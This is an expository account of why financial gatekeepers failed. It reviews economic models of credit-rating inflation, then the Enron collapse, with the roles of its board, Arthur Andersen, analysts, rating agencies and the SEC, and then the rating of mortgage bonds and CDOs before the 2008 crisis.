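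The licence argument depends on whether regulators would withdraw a checker's licence after a bad failure. If they would, the checker has more to lose and is more careful. Otherwise, the licence protects it from losing business when investors stop trusting its work. A licence also protects rating agencies as a group more than any one agency, since a client who must buy a rating may still be able to choose the agency. That choice pushes agencies to be accurate only if clients want accuracy, and issuers who pay for their own ratings often want a high grade.

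### Three models of credit ratings

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, model a single agency that rates complex products over many periods. Investors don't know whether it always tells the truth or will lie when lying pays. The agency can recognize bad products but earns more by approving them. If a product it rated highly fails, it loses its reputation. An agency willing to lie may still tell the truth at first to build investors' trust. Once its reputation is high enough, honesty adds little to it, and the agency gives every bad product a good rating.

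In Mathis and colleagues' model, a rating agency inflates its ratings when complex products supply a large part of its income. If enough income comes from other work, such as rating ordinary company bonds, the agency stays honest to protect it, just as the auditor in DeAngelo's model stays honest to protect its income from other clients. The model predicts that ratings will deteriorate after a good run, as complex products become a bigger part of the business, until failures destroy investors' confidence. A long clean record is therefore poor evidence of what an agency will do next. Mathis and colleagues propose that issuers pay a central platform, which would choose and pay the agency.

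*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds competing agencies and two kinds of investor. Issuers can see a rating before deciding whether to buy it, and they publish only the ratings they like. Sophisticated investors allow for this, while trusting investors take published ratings at face value.

Suppose half of all products are good, and two agencies each judge a product correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. An issuer asks both and publishes only favourable ratings. If only one rating appears, a trusting investor thinks the product has an 80% chance of being good. A sophisticated investor realizes the other agency must have disagreed, and puts the chance at 50%.

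In this example both agencies are honest. In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies may inflate their ratings, weighing the extra fees against the damage to their reputation if the product fails. They do this more in booms, when there are more trusting investors and failures are less likely to expose them. A second agency can leave investors worse off because it gives issuers another place to seek a favorable rating. Proposed remedies include making issuers pay before they see the rating and publishing every rating an agency produces.

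Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that published ratings can be too high even if no agency lies. Each agency's estimate is right on average, but the issuer publishes the most favourable one and investors don't allow for this selection. Estimates for simple products are so similar that the issuer gains little by shopping around. They vary more for complex products, so the most favourable one can be much too high.

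For example, suppose each agency estimates what a bond is worth, with independent, bell-shaped errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of $1, as for a simple bond, the higher of two estimates will be about 56 cents too high on average. If the standard deviation is $10, as for a complex bond, the higher of two will be about $5.64 too high and the highest of three about $8.46 too high. An issuer that has to pay $1 per bond for a second opinion would shop only for ratings of the complex bond. More competition among honest agencies makes the bias worse. The bias would be smaller if investors ordered the ratings, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for ratings might then collapse.

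Researchers could tell the models apart by looking at the ratings that issuers never published. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, including these would make the average rating accurate, but in Mathis and colleagues' model, ratings would be too generous even if issuers published all of them and the market had only one agency. Issuers could also publish selectively while agencies inflate their ratings, as in Bolton and colleagues' model.

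### When several names share the blame

When several checkers approve the same fraud, investors may divide the blame among them, leaving each with less to lose. In the audit example, a lone auditor loses a fifth of its other clients if exposed. If three similar firms share that loss equally, each expects to lose $13.2 million, more than the $10 million it gains by approving. If four share it, each expects to lose $9.9 million, so all four are willing to sign.

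An extra checker can also make exposure more likely, which works in the other direction. If N checkers share the blame equally, the condition for each becomes

p × L / N > G.

Adding a second checker therefore strengthens each checker's incentive only if it more than doubles the chance of exposure. That is possible if the chance starts at 20%, but not if it starts at 60%.

Investors don't have to divide blame among the firms that approved a fraud. Partnoy quotes the legal scholar Mitu Gulati, who expected defrauded investors to blame the investment bank as well as the company's managers. If investors avoid every firm that approved the fraud, each firm loses as much as it would have as the only checker, so adding checkers doesn't weaken its incentive to check carefully. This works best when investors can see what each firm examined and missed.

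Investors often cannot check individual gatekeepers, and Partnoy suggests that such investors will judge all gatekeepers by the average. Each gatekeeper then gains by being a little more generous to clients than its rivals are, since most of the damage falls on their reputations, and eventually nobody has reason to trust any of them.

Checkers also have a reason to agree with one another because they share the blame if they are all wrong. Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who want to look competent. Competent managers tend to receive similar information, so a manager who makes the same mistake as others looks more competent than one who makes a mistake alone. A manager who decides second may therefore copy the first and ignore contrary information. A second rating agency with the same concern could repeat the first one's grade even if its own analysis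 suggested a lower one. Investors would then have two ratings that both reflect the first agency's judgment.

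## Enron and its watchdogs

Enron started as a gas pipeline company, and by 2000 most of its revenue came from trading energy contracts. It was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Its board, its auditor Arthur Andersen, Wall Street analysts, three rating agencies and the SEC had all been watching it. The fullest account of what each did is the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). The committee's staff based it on interviews, hearings, and documents from the SEC and Enron. They investigated the SEC in depth and the analysts and rating agencies more lightly, and they described much of the fraud as alleged because criminal cases were still under way.

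### How Enron kept debt off its books

A special purpose entity is a company or partnership that a business sets up for one limited job, such as holding a particular asset. According to *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, a business could treat such an entity as an outsider in its accounts only if an independent owner invested at least 3% of the value of the entity's assets and kept that money at risk. That owner also had to control the entity.

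Suppose Enron wants $100 million. If it borrows the money from a bank, its balance sheet shows $100 million of new debt. It could instead sell a share in a power plant for $100 million to a new entity, which raises $3 million from an outside investor and borrows $97 million from a bank. The loan then appears only in the entity's accounts. But if Enron has promised to cover the loan should the plant lose value, its shareholders bear much the same risk as if Enron had borrowed the money itself.

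Under the rule, Enron would have had to put the entire $97 million on its balance sheet if the outsider had invested only $2 million, or if the $3 million had really been Enron's.

In 1997 Enron needed a new partner to replace a pension fund in an investment partnership, or it would have had to report the partnership's debt as its own. It helped Michael Kopper, who reported to its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, form an entity called Chewco to buy out the fund. Chewco did not meet the conditions for staying off Enron's books, and neither did a structure involving LJM1, a partnership that Fastow ran. When Enron corrected both errors in November 2001, it added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and cut its reported profit by more than a quarter in each of 1997 and 1999.

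Enron also hid losses using entities linked to a second Fastow partnership, LJM2. These entities agreed to compensate Enron if its stakes in various businesses fell in value. But they could cover large losses only with Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Powers and colleagues estimated that these deals inflated Enron's profits by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

### The board and Arthur Andersen

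Enron's directors had approved partnerships that let Fastow, the chief financial officer, negotiate against his own company. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents. It concluded that the directors had known about the risky accounting and ignored warning signs for years, though the directors argued that managers had misled them. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, the board and its committees met only about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated transactions. Each director received about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the national average.

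The law lets directors rely on experts when it is reasonable to do so, so it matters what Andersen told Enron's board. In their inquiry, Powers and colleagues faulted Andersen for failing to tell the board of concerns about Enron's controls over the partnership deals, while the Senate subcommittee found that Andersen had warned the board of "high-risk accounting". Both findings may be right, since a firm can warn about accounting without mentioning its concerns about controls. But Powers, Troubh and Winokur were Enron directors, and Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee, so they had some reason to blame the auditor. They also had only limited access to Andersen's working papers.

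Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. According to Enron's records, Andersen billed it $5.7 million, on top of the regular audit fees, for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions. Andersen had helped design the entities that were supposed to protect Enron from losses, so its auditors were checking the results of their own firm's advice.

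Andersen's internal papers show that it had doubts about Enron. In a yearly risk analysis, Andersen raised concern about the company's "form over substance transactions." On February 6, 2001, Andersen partners held their annual meeting on whether to keep Enron as a client. An e-mail about the meeting described Enron's accounting as aggressive and noted how much the company depended on completing transactions to meet its financial targets. Andersen kept the client, and two months later Enron filed its accounts for 2000 with Andersen's approval.

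Andersen had also enlisted Enron to help protect its consulting business. In 2000, the SEC proposed to stop auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Kenneth Lay, then Enron's chief executive, wrote to the SEC to object. David Duncan, a former Andersen partner, later testified that he and an Andersen lobbyist had asked Lay to write the letter. In the end, the SEC mainly required companies to disclose the fees, and Congress banned many of these services only in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

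### What the analysts recommended

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced large losses and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. The next day, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships. All 15 of the major analysts covering Enron were then telling investors to buy the stock. The committee's staff tracked their recommendations through the following weeks, along with Enron's credit ratings:

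| Date in 2001 | Event | Analysts advising "buy" | Standard & Poor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 17 | Newspaper reports on Fastow's partnerships | 15 of 15 | BBB+ |
| October 24 | Fastow resigns | 12 | BBB+ |
| October 31 | Enron reveals a formal SEC investigation | 10 | BBB+ |
| November 8 | Enron says it will correct over four years of accounts | 10 | BBB |
| November 28 | A rescue merger collapses | 4 | B- |

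Enron's managers misled the analysts, who told the Senate that the company had deceived them like everyone else. But when Bethany McLean of *Fortune* questioned in a March 2001 article whether Enron was overpriced, analysts at three large banks told her that they could not work out how the company made its money, though all three believed in it.

Some investors and researchers had reached the opposite conclusion from the same public documents. James Chanos, who ran an investment firm, began betting against the stock in November 2000. In May 2001, Off Wall Street, an independent research firm, valued the shares at $30 when they were trading near $60. It cited the partnership Fastow headed and Enron's sale of unused fiber-optic cable to a related party, a sale that had lifted earnings above expectations. Before November 2001, six of eight independent investment newsletters had advised selling.

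The most obvious difference between these skeptics and the bank analysts was who paid them. Enron issued securities about 30 times in 2000 and 2001, and the banks wanted that work. According to an internal memo at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, Enron threatened in 1998 to withhold business because of the Merrill analyst's rating. The analyst soon left, and a successor upgraded the stock to a "buy". The analysts who testified denied that their banks' business with Enron had influenced them, but their bonuses depended partly on the banks' overall profits.

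The comparison is suggestive, but it somewhat overstates the skeptics' skill, because people remember the ones who turned out to be right. Measuring how much better they were would require counting the sound companies they also told people to sell. And they had concluded that the stock was overpriced, which is easier to see than fraud.

Conflicts of interest only partly explain what the analysts wrote. On October 19, Curt Launer of the bank Credit Suisse First Boston reassured clients that Fastow's partnerships had been "subject to appropriate scrutiny by Enron's board, outside auditors and outside legal counsel". He offered other gatekeepers' work as evidence that the deals were sound, but the board had barely examined the deals and the auditor had helped design several of them.

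Banks had invested in Fastow's partnerships, but confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling their own analysts how the partnerships worked. This resembles Tuch's case of the accountant with the invoice and the lawyer with the letter, except that both gatekeepers worked for the same bank.

### Footnote 16 and the rating agencies

Enron's accounts for 2000 did contain a warning. Footnote 16 described transactions with an unnamed "Related Party" controlled by "a senior officer of Enron". One was the $100 million cable sale, on which Enron recorded a $67 million profit. The note was very hard to follow and omitted Enron's promise to protect the buyer's investors from losses. The proxy statement, a separate document for shareholders, identified the officer as Fastow and the related party as the partnership LJM2.

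Analysts at Moody's and Fitch told committee staff that they had not understood exactly what the footnote referred to. They were concerned only with the effect on Enron's cash flow, which they thought the company had disclosed elsewhere. Standard & Poor's analysts assumed without checking that the note was about entities they had already rated. They had not read the proxy statement and did not know how its account of such transactions might differ from the annual report's.

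The rating agencies could have pressed Enron for details. SEC rules allowed companies to give them confidential information that other analysts could not get, and Enron badly needed their approval to keep trading. The agencies asked how much Enron's trading business earned, which Moody's chief credit officer called fundamental to a credit analysis. Enron replied that it didn't have that level of detail. The agencies accepted this answer, and none threatened to withdraw Enron's rating.

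When senators asked whether the rating agencies should have pressed harder, Ronald Barone of Standard & Poor's answered, "we rely on the audited financial statements", and added that they were not forensic accountants. All three agencies told committee staff that they left it to a company's auditor to judge whether its accounting was too aggressive. Barone also said they relied on what senior managers told them, reasoning that honesty was in the managers' own interest.

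This trust had limits. Standard & Poor's treated Enron as having $2 billion to $4 billion more debt than its balance sheet showed, and all three agencies resisted Enron's requests for a higher rating. But Enron had disguised an estimated $7 billion to $8 billion of loans as commodity trades. Barone complained at a Senate hearing that the company had concealed such transactions, but he had already acknowledged to committee staff that Standard & Poor's never specifically asked about them.

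On November 2, Barone and a colleague told investors they were confident there would be no more surprises. Enron's managers had told the two only that they themselves did not know what else might emerge. A week later, Standard & Poor's lowered the rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The downgrade triggered a clause, unknown to any of the agencies, that let a lender demand early repayment of $690 million. The agencies still kept Enron at investment grade until November 28, four days before the bankruptcy, and said they had done so solely because the merger might save the company.

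The three agencies may have had another reason to delay. Enron would have to repay a further $3.3 billion if any of them cut its rating below investment grade while its share price was also low. A downgrade could therefore help cause the default it was meant to predict, which gives an agency a reason to wait even if it isn't relying on other watchdogs' checks. The committee's staff described these repayment terms but did not test whether they had affected the timing.

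### What the SEC left to others

In 1992, the SEC's staff agreed not to object to one of Enron's most important accounting methods, which let its gas trading business record the expected profit from a long contract on the day it signed the deal. This method works reasonably well when there is a market price to go by, but for a contract running many years, Enron had to estimate future prices itself. Optimistic estimates produced higher reported profits and larger bonuses.

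Enron had supported its request with letters from Andersen and a second audit firm, Ernst & Young. The SEC's staff noted that Enron had promised to use market prices or other objective data, and had said that independent auditors could verify how it separated the risk of price changes from the other risks in each contract. The staff never checked whether Enron kept those promises and had no procedure for doing so.

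They also did not review Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. They had finished reviewing the 1997 report in February 1999 and aimed to review each company every three years, so Enron was not due again until 2002. They missed that goal for about 53% of public companies. In fiscal year 2001, they reviewed the financial statements in only about 16% of the annual reports filed.

SEC reviewers checked that a company had explained its accounting clearly and left the auditor to test the numbers. According to CNN/Money (2002), Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the committee, complained that the SEC had left the search for fraud largely to auditors and boards.

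It's not clear that investors would have been saved much if the SEC had reviewed the reports it missed. Its reviewers had already failed to find false figures in the accounts for 1997. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs identified several passages in the report for 2000 that should have prompted questions. But Enron filed that report only in April 2001, and the committee's staff conceded that a normal review would probably have done no more than hasten the collapse. They thought regular reviews over several years would have been more likely to help.

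### Rival explanations for the failure

The most direct evidence that the watchdogs assumed others had checked comes from the rating agencies, Launer and the SEC. Barone was explaining a failure after the event, when "we relied on the auditor" is also a convenient excuse. Launer's note and the SEC's 1992 decision are better evidence because both predate Enron's collapse. They show that the watchdogs relied on other people's work, but not that they were free-riding in the economists' sense. Establishing that would require evidence that Standard & Poor's would have read the proxy statement if Enron had had no auditor, and the Senate's evidence does not show this.

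Reliance on other checkers cannot explain Andersen's conduct, because Andersen looked at the accounts itself, worried about what it saw and approved them anyway. Its fees are the most likely reason. The Senate staff found it hard to believe that $27 million of consulting work had not created a serious conflict of interest, though they had no document in which a partner admitted approving something to protect the fees. The partners may also have persuaded themselves that the accounts were aggressive but within the rules. The 3% test encouraged this kind of thinking, because it let an auditor check whether a deal met a narrow requirement instead of whether Enron had really got rid of the risk.

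The staff thought rating agencies were freer of conflict than bank analysts, because issuers had to get ratings from one of very few firms and the agencies therefore had little need to please them. If that is right, a checker can fail badly without a strong motive to approve. But an agency whose clients have to buy its ratings also loses little business through careless work, as Partnoy argued about regulatory licences. The staff wondered whether the agencies' near-immunity from lawsuits and the lack of oversight had made them less diligent.

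Management's deception made the fraud harder to find. Fastow misrepresented his financial interest in the partnerships to the board, and a few weeks before announcing a large write-down, Enron assured Moody's that it did not expect one. But management had published both footnote 16 and the proxy statement. Deception therefore better explains why the watchdogs did not know the full size of the problem than why they asked so few questions about the part they could see.

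Some of the failures look like plain incompetence. Professional credit analysts should know what a proxy statement contains, and a board should spend more than an hour on a complicated deal. But incompetence is a poor explanation for Andersen's failure, because the firm understood the accounting well enough to help design it.

The layers probably failed for different reasons. Andersen knew about the danger and had money at stake. The analysts had a similar conflict of interest, while the rating agencies and the SEC relied on the audit and checked too little themselves. Andersen's failure did the most damage because so many of the others depended on its work.

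### Coffee's account and Andersen's end

Coffee considered Enron too unusual a company to prove by itself that corporate governance in general had failed, but he thought it illustrated how gatekeepers fail. During the 1990s, he argued, gatekeepers came to risk less and gain more by giving in to their clients. The committee's staff went further and rejected the idea that Enron was an isolated case. They noted that companies had corrected their published accounts three times in 1981 and 270 times in 2001, and that every major audit firm had recently been involved in at least one significant fraud case. These figures are consistent with Coffee's account, although the number of corrections also depends on how hard people look for errors.

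His explanation fits Andersen and the bank analysts better than it fits the rating agencies. In 1982 the SEC had shielded the agencies from an important form of legal liability for careless ratings, so their exposure to lawsuits was already low before the 1990s. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, was more optimistic about reputation, telling the Senate that it gave the agencies enough reason to be diligent and citing their good record. The staff replied that most companies are honest, so an agency can be right nearly all the time without looking much beyond the published accounts. A good record is therefore weak evidence of how an agency will handle the rare company that lies.

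In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice for shredding documents about Enron, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that summer. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The case was about the shredding, so neither the verdict nor its reversal settled whether Andersen had knowingly approved false accounts.

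Andersen's collapse is hard to reconcile with DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms, because Andersen was one of the five largest in the world and Enron's $52 million in fees can only have been a small part of its income. The collapse fits better with Fox's point that each partner bears only a share of the damage, since Enron was probably a large part of the business of the partners who handled its account.

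## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated bonds backed by American home loans using loan data that nobody had audited. When they rated Enron, they had relied on an auditor who had looked at the company's books. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of these mortgage bonds between 2000 and 2007, and gave 90% of them by value its top grade, Aaa. It later downgraded about four fifths of the Aaa bonds issued in 2006.

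Three official bodies investigated why. The SEC's staff reported in July 2008 after a ten-month examination of the agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, finished its work in January 2011. Its majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, while four of its ten members dissented. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in April 2011 after a two-year bipartisan inquiry.

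### Turning home loans into AAA bonds

An investment bank bought thousands of home loans and put them in a special purpose entity, the kind of company Enron used to hide debt. The entity sold bonds to investors and paid them from the borrowers' monthly payments. These residential mortgage-backed securities, or mortgage bonds, were divided into tranches, which took losses in a fixed order.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report, describes a typical structure in which a $100 million pool of loans backs $80 million of AAA bonds, $15 million rated AA or A, $3 million rated BBB and a bottom tranche of $2 million. The bottom tranche takes the first $2 million of losses. The BBB tranche takes the next $3 million, so it is worthless once losses reach $5 million. The AAA investors lose nothing until losses pass $20 million.

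Banks then pooled BBB tranches from many such deals and cut the pool into new tranches, creating a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). In the staff's typical example, 76% of the bonds the CDO issued were rated AAA, although the bonds it held were rated BBB.

The argument for this was diversification. Local layoffs might ruin one pool of loans, but the BBB tranches of dozens of pools from all over the country seemed unlikely to fail together. But each BBB tranche is so thin that if a national slump pushes losses above 5% in every pool, it wipes out all the BBB tranches at once. The CDO then has no money to pay even its AAA investors, while the AAA investors in the original mortgage bonds have lost nothing.

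Even a small correlation between defaults can make a CDO's top tranche much riskier. Suppose a CDO holds 100 equal bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and paying nothing if it does. Each bond would be rated Ba3, three steps below investment grade, under Moody's benchmarks for expected loss. The top tranche has first claim on 76% of the pool, so it loses money only if at least 25 bonds default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 55 billion.

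If there is a 2% chance of a housing slump in which each bond's chance of default jumps to 40%, and the chance in normal times is lowered to about 4.3%, the overall figure is still 5%. An analyst studying any one bond would see no difference. In a slump, however, about 40 bonds default together and the top tranche loses 21% of its money. The table shows how the top tranche's grade changes with the chance of a slump.

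| Chance of a slump | Correlation of defaults | Expected loss on the top tranche | Grade by Moody's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Almost nothing | Aaa |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.21% | A2 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.42% | Baa1 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 1.05% | Baa3 |

A correlation of 0.05 means that when one bond defaults, the chance that another does rises from 5% to about 10%. That increase is enough to lower the top tranche's rating seven steps, from Aaa to Baa1. The agencies allowed for correlation between defaults, but they set it using historical data and assumptions, and the data contained no national housing collapse since the 1930s.

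### What the lenders and banks checked

The lender dealt with the borrower, directly or through a broker, and was best placed to check the borrower's income, but many lenders lost interest in doing so once they could sell the loan. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at the lender New Century, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the meaning of a good loan had changed from one that pays to one that could be sold. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, includes her testimony and describes lenders approving borrowers based on low introductory payments, with little thought for what would happen when the payments rose.

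Some lenders had good evidence that their own loans were bad. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a 2003 internal review at Long Beach, a lender owned by the bank Washington Mutual, found critical errors in 109 of 271 loans and judged them unacceptable. Washington Mutual's lawyers stopped Long Beach from turning its loans into bonds until it improved.

Before buying a pool of loans, an investment bank often hired a due diligence firm to examine a sample. Clayton Holdings was the largest of these firms. Its reviewers compared each loan file with the lender's guidelines. This tested whether the lender had followed its own rules, but gave little evidence of whether those rules were sensible.

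Clayton gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission its results for January 2006 to June 2007, when it examined 911,039 loans, as HuffPost reported. According to *All In*, a chapter of the commission's final report, about 54% of the loans met the guidelines, and another 18% fell short but had strengths that made up for it. The remaining 28% failed. Banks "waived in" 39% of the failures, meaning that they bought those loans anyway. These made up about 100,000 loans, or 11% of all those Clayton examined. Columbia Journalism Review, citing testimony by Clayton's former president, D. Keith Johnson, reports that almost half the loans missed the benchmarks, but this includes the 18% with offsetting strengths.

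The banks rejected the other 61% of the failed loans, so the check had some effect. Its main limitation was that it covered only a sample. Suppose a bank buys 5,000 loans and has 500 of them examined. At Clayton's average rates, 140 fail and the bank rejects 85. If the 4,500 unexamined loans are of the same quality, the bank also buys 1,260 loans that would have failed. There would be fewer if the bank had picked the riskiest-looking loans for the sample. Clayton said that industry analysts had misinterpreted its reports, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Clayton Defends Non-Agency MBS Due Diligence*. A loan that breaks a guideline may still be repaid. But the banks knew from the samples how often the lenders broke their own rules, and they could have examined more loans or refused the pool.

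Johnson testified that he took the data to Standard & Poor's, Fitch and the executive team at Moody's, and suggested that it would help them grade the tranches. None of the agencies adopted it. Johnson said this was because the first agency to do so would have lost market share. The commission reviewed many of the prospectuses that banks gave to investors and found that they also left out the results.

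### What the rating agencies checked

To rate a mortgage bond, Moody's used a model to estimate how much the pool of loans would lose. The model's inputs included the borrowers' credit scores, the size of each loan relative to the value of the house, and whether the borrower's income was documented. Lawyers studied the contracts, and a committee of analysts and managers voted on the ratings. Throughout this process, Moody's took the loan data as given. The SEC's staff found that the rating agencies did not verify the data or require anyone else to verify it.

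In one example from Moody's model, raising the average loan-to-value ratio by 10 percentage points increased the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. If optimistic appraisals hid that increase, even an accurate model would underestimate the expected loss by more than a third.

When Moody's rated a CDO, it estimated each bond's chance of default from the bond's existing rating and did not re-examine the underlying loans. Moody's had often assigned that rating itself, so it was relying on its own earlier work. Any mistake in a bond's rating carried over into the CDO's rating, and hiring a more careful CDO analyst would not have helped.

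The SEC (2008) also found that none of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage bonds and CDOs. They didn't always record why they departed from their models, and their checks on old ratings appeared less thorough than those on new ones. Some struggled to keep up as deals grew in number and complexity. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said that when agencies lacked the staff to do the job properly, they often cut corners.

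### Insurers, investors and regulators

Bond insurers promised, for a fee, to pay investors if a bond failed. The two best known, Ambac and MBIA, had insured billions of dollars of CDOs and bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). Because an insurer's ability to pay depended on its finances, the rating agencies rated the insurers too. In December 2007, with the mortgage market already collapsing, Standard & Poor's confirmed both insurers' AAA ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that one of its reasons was the quality of the CDOs they had insured, which it judged by those CDOs' AAA ratings. The insurers' ratings therefore relied on the accuracy of CDO ratings, even though the insurance was supposed to protect investors if those ratings were wrong.

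Most investors could do little to check the ratings. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, said that investors generally couldn't get data on individual loans and that many of them couldn't follow the methods of analysis. Some traders still formed their own view. An index that tracked the cost of insuring BBB mortgage bonds started at 100 and had dropped to 67 by February 27, 2007. Moody's did not downgrade bonds of that grade on a large scale until October, but even the drop in the index came too late to warn anyone who had bought the bonds in 2006.

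Regulators had relied on rating agencies for decades before 2008. In 1931 the federal regulator of national banks ruled that a bank could carry a traded bond at its book value only if the bond was rated BBB or better. In 1975 the SEC began to use ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. It worried that agencies would inflate ratings because brokers wanted high ones, so it accepted ratings only from agencies it had recognized. The main requirement for recognition was that users of ratings already considered the agency credible, which meant the SEC was relying on the market's opinion of the agencies.

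Later rules spread the practice to mortgage bonds. A 1984 law let federally chartered institutions invest in mortgage securities that had one of the two highest grades. In 1989 the government allowed pension funds to buy asset-backed securities rated A or better. In 2001 bank regulators passed a rule requiring five times as much capital for a BBB security as for a AAA one. Under the usual 8% standard, a bank needed $8 million of capital to hold $100 million of BBB mortgage bonds, and $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA bonds. Turning BBB bonds into AAA bonds was therefore valuable to banks even if it didn't reduce the risk.

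The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that rules relying on credit ratings put pressure on agencies to inflate them. Partnoy had described this "regulatory licence" in 2001. None of these rules required the regulator to test a rating before using it, and the Dodd-Frank Act later required regulators to stop relying on ratings. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), Raiter, who ran mortgage ratings at Standard & Poor's until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes of the failure.

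In a 1999 case against the owner of Standard & Poor's, a judge accepted the agency's disclaimer that ratings are only opinions and ruled that an investor had been unreasonable to rely on one.

Other regulators supervised the lenders directly and sometimes saw the problem clearly. Examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision repeatedly reported weak lending standards, high error rates and poor loans at Washington Mutual. Yet the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that for years the office did little beyond asking the bank's executives to improve.

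### How many AAA ratings survived

American house prices began to fall in 2006 and were down 31% by early 2009. On July 10, 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 tranches of subprime mortgage bonds in one afternoon, and Standard & Poor's put 612 on watch for a downgrade. More waves followed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff traced what happened to the bonds that Moody's had rated in 2006:

| Issued in 2006 | Downgraded | Missed payments of principal |
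|---|---|---|
| Mortgage bonds rated Aaa | About 80% | Just under 10% |
| Mortgage bonds rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDO bonds rated Aaa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDO bonds rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Most of the Aaa mortgage bonds in the table were downgraded, but by 2010 nine in ten were still paying what they had promised. The CDOs' Aaa bonds did fail, about as often as the Baa mortgage bonds that many of the CDOs owned. Pooling the Baa bonds had given investors almost no protection, as one would expect if those bonds all failed together.

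Even the mortgage bonds did far worse than an Aaa grade implies. Moody's benchmark for Aaa is an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. If a tenth of the bonds missed payments and each of those lost only 1% of its value, the average loss would still be about 60 times the benchmark.

The mass downgrades themselves shocked the markets and forced sales of bonds that had lost their investment-grade ratings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations considered them, perhaps more than any other single event, the immediate trigger of the financial crisis.

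### Ratings above the agency's own model

An agency can get a rating wrong because its model is wrong or because it overrides the model. Griffin and Tang (2009) separated the two in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* They used data from one of the three big agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, and compared the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's model allowed for each CDO with the size of the tranche that the agency actually rated AAA.

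The agency's model was fairly standard, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built. But the AAA share the model calculated had a correlation of only 0.49 with the actual share. In 84% of cases, the agency approved a larger AAA tranche than its model allowed, and the average AAA tranche exceeded the model's limit by 12.1% of the CDO. A larger AAA tranche leaves a thinner cushion of lower tranches to absorb losses, which makes every AAA bond in the deal riskier.

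The agency raised the AAA share most for the CDOs that scored worst in the model. For the lowest-scoring fifth, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points to reach 69.4%. For the highest-scoring fifth, the agency added almost nothing, and the AAA share was 85.3%.

Griffin and Tang found that factors that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced CDO manager or insurance that the model leaves out, did not explain analysts' adjustments. They also found that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Those CDOs had the weakest results under the model, so they might have done badly in any case, but their weak results were a reason for analysts to have followed the model.

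The agency also did not meet its own published standard for how rarely a AAA bond should default. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met it, and more than nine in ten met only the looser standard for AA. This added 2.7% to the AAA share, less than the adjustments did. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the bonds it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average and, across the sample, would have been worth about $86 billion less. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Griffin and Tang 2012) keeps the central finding that adjustments were larger for deals with smaller model-implied AAA tranches.

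### Explaining the inflated ratings

The agencies said they had made an honest mistake, as had almost everyone else. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody, from homeowners to regulators, had anticipated what was happening. He also pointed out that the SEC had found no evidence that his firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang concede that this seems correct, since the direct evidence of misconduct was mostly a few embarrassing e-mails out of more than two million that the SEC examined. In the most famous of them, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

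This defence has more merit than critics usually allow, because firms that did not sell ratings also misjudged mortgage risk. Golden West, a California lender, had every reason to be careful because it kept its loans instead of selling them, and it did not need to please anyone with a rating. It simulated what would happen if house prices fell, and according to its co-owner Herbert Sandler, its losses matched the simulations for 25 years. The losses jumped after another bank bought it and the housing market turned. AIG, the insurance group that the government rescued in September 2008, had also used its own models to decide how much CDO risk to take on.

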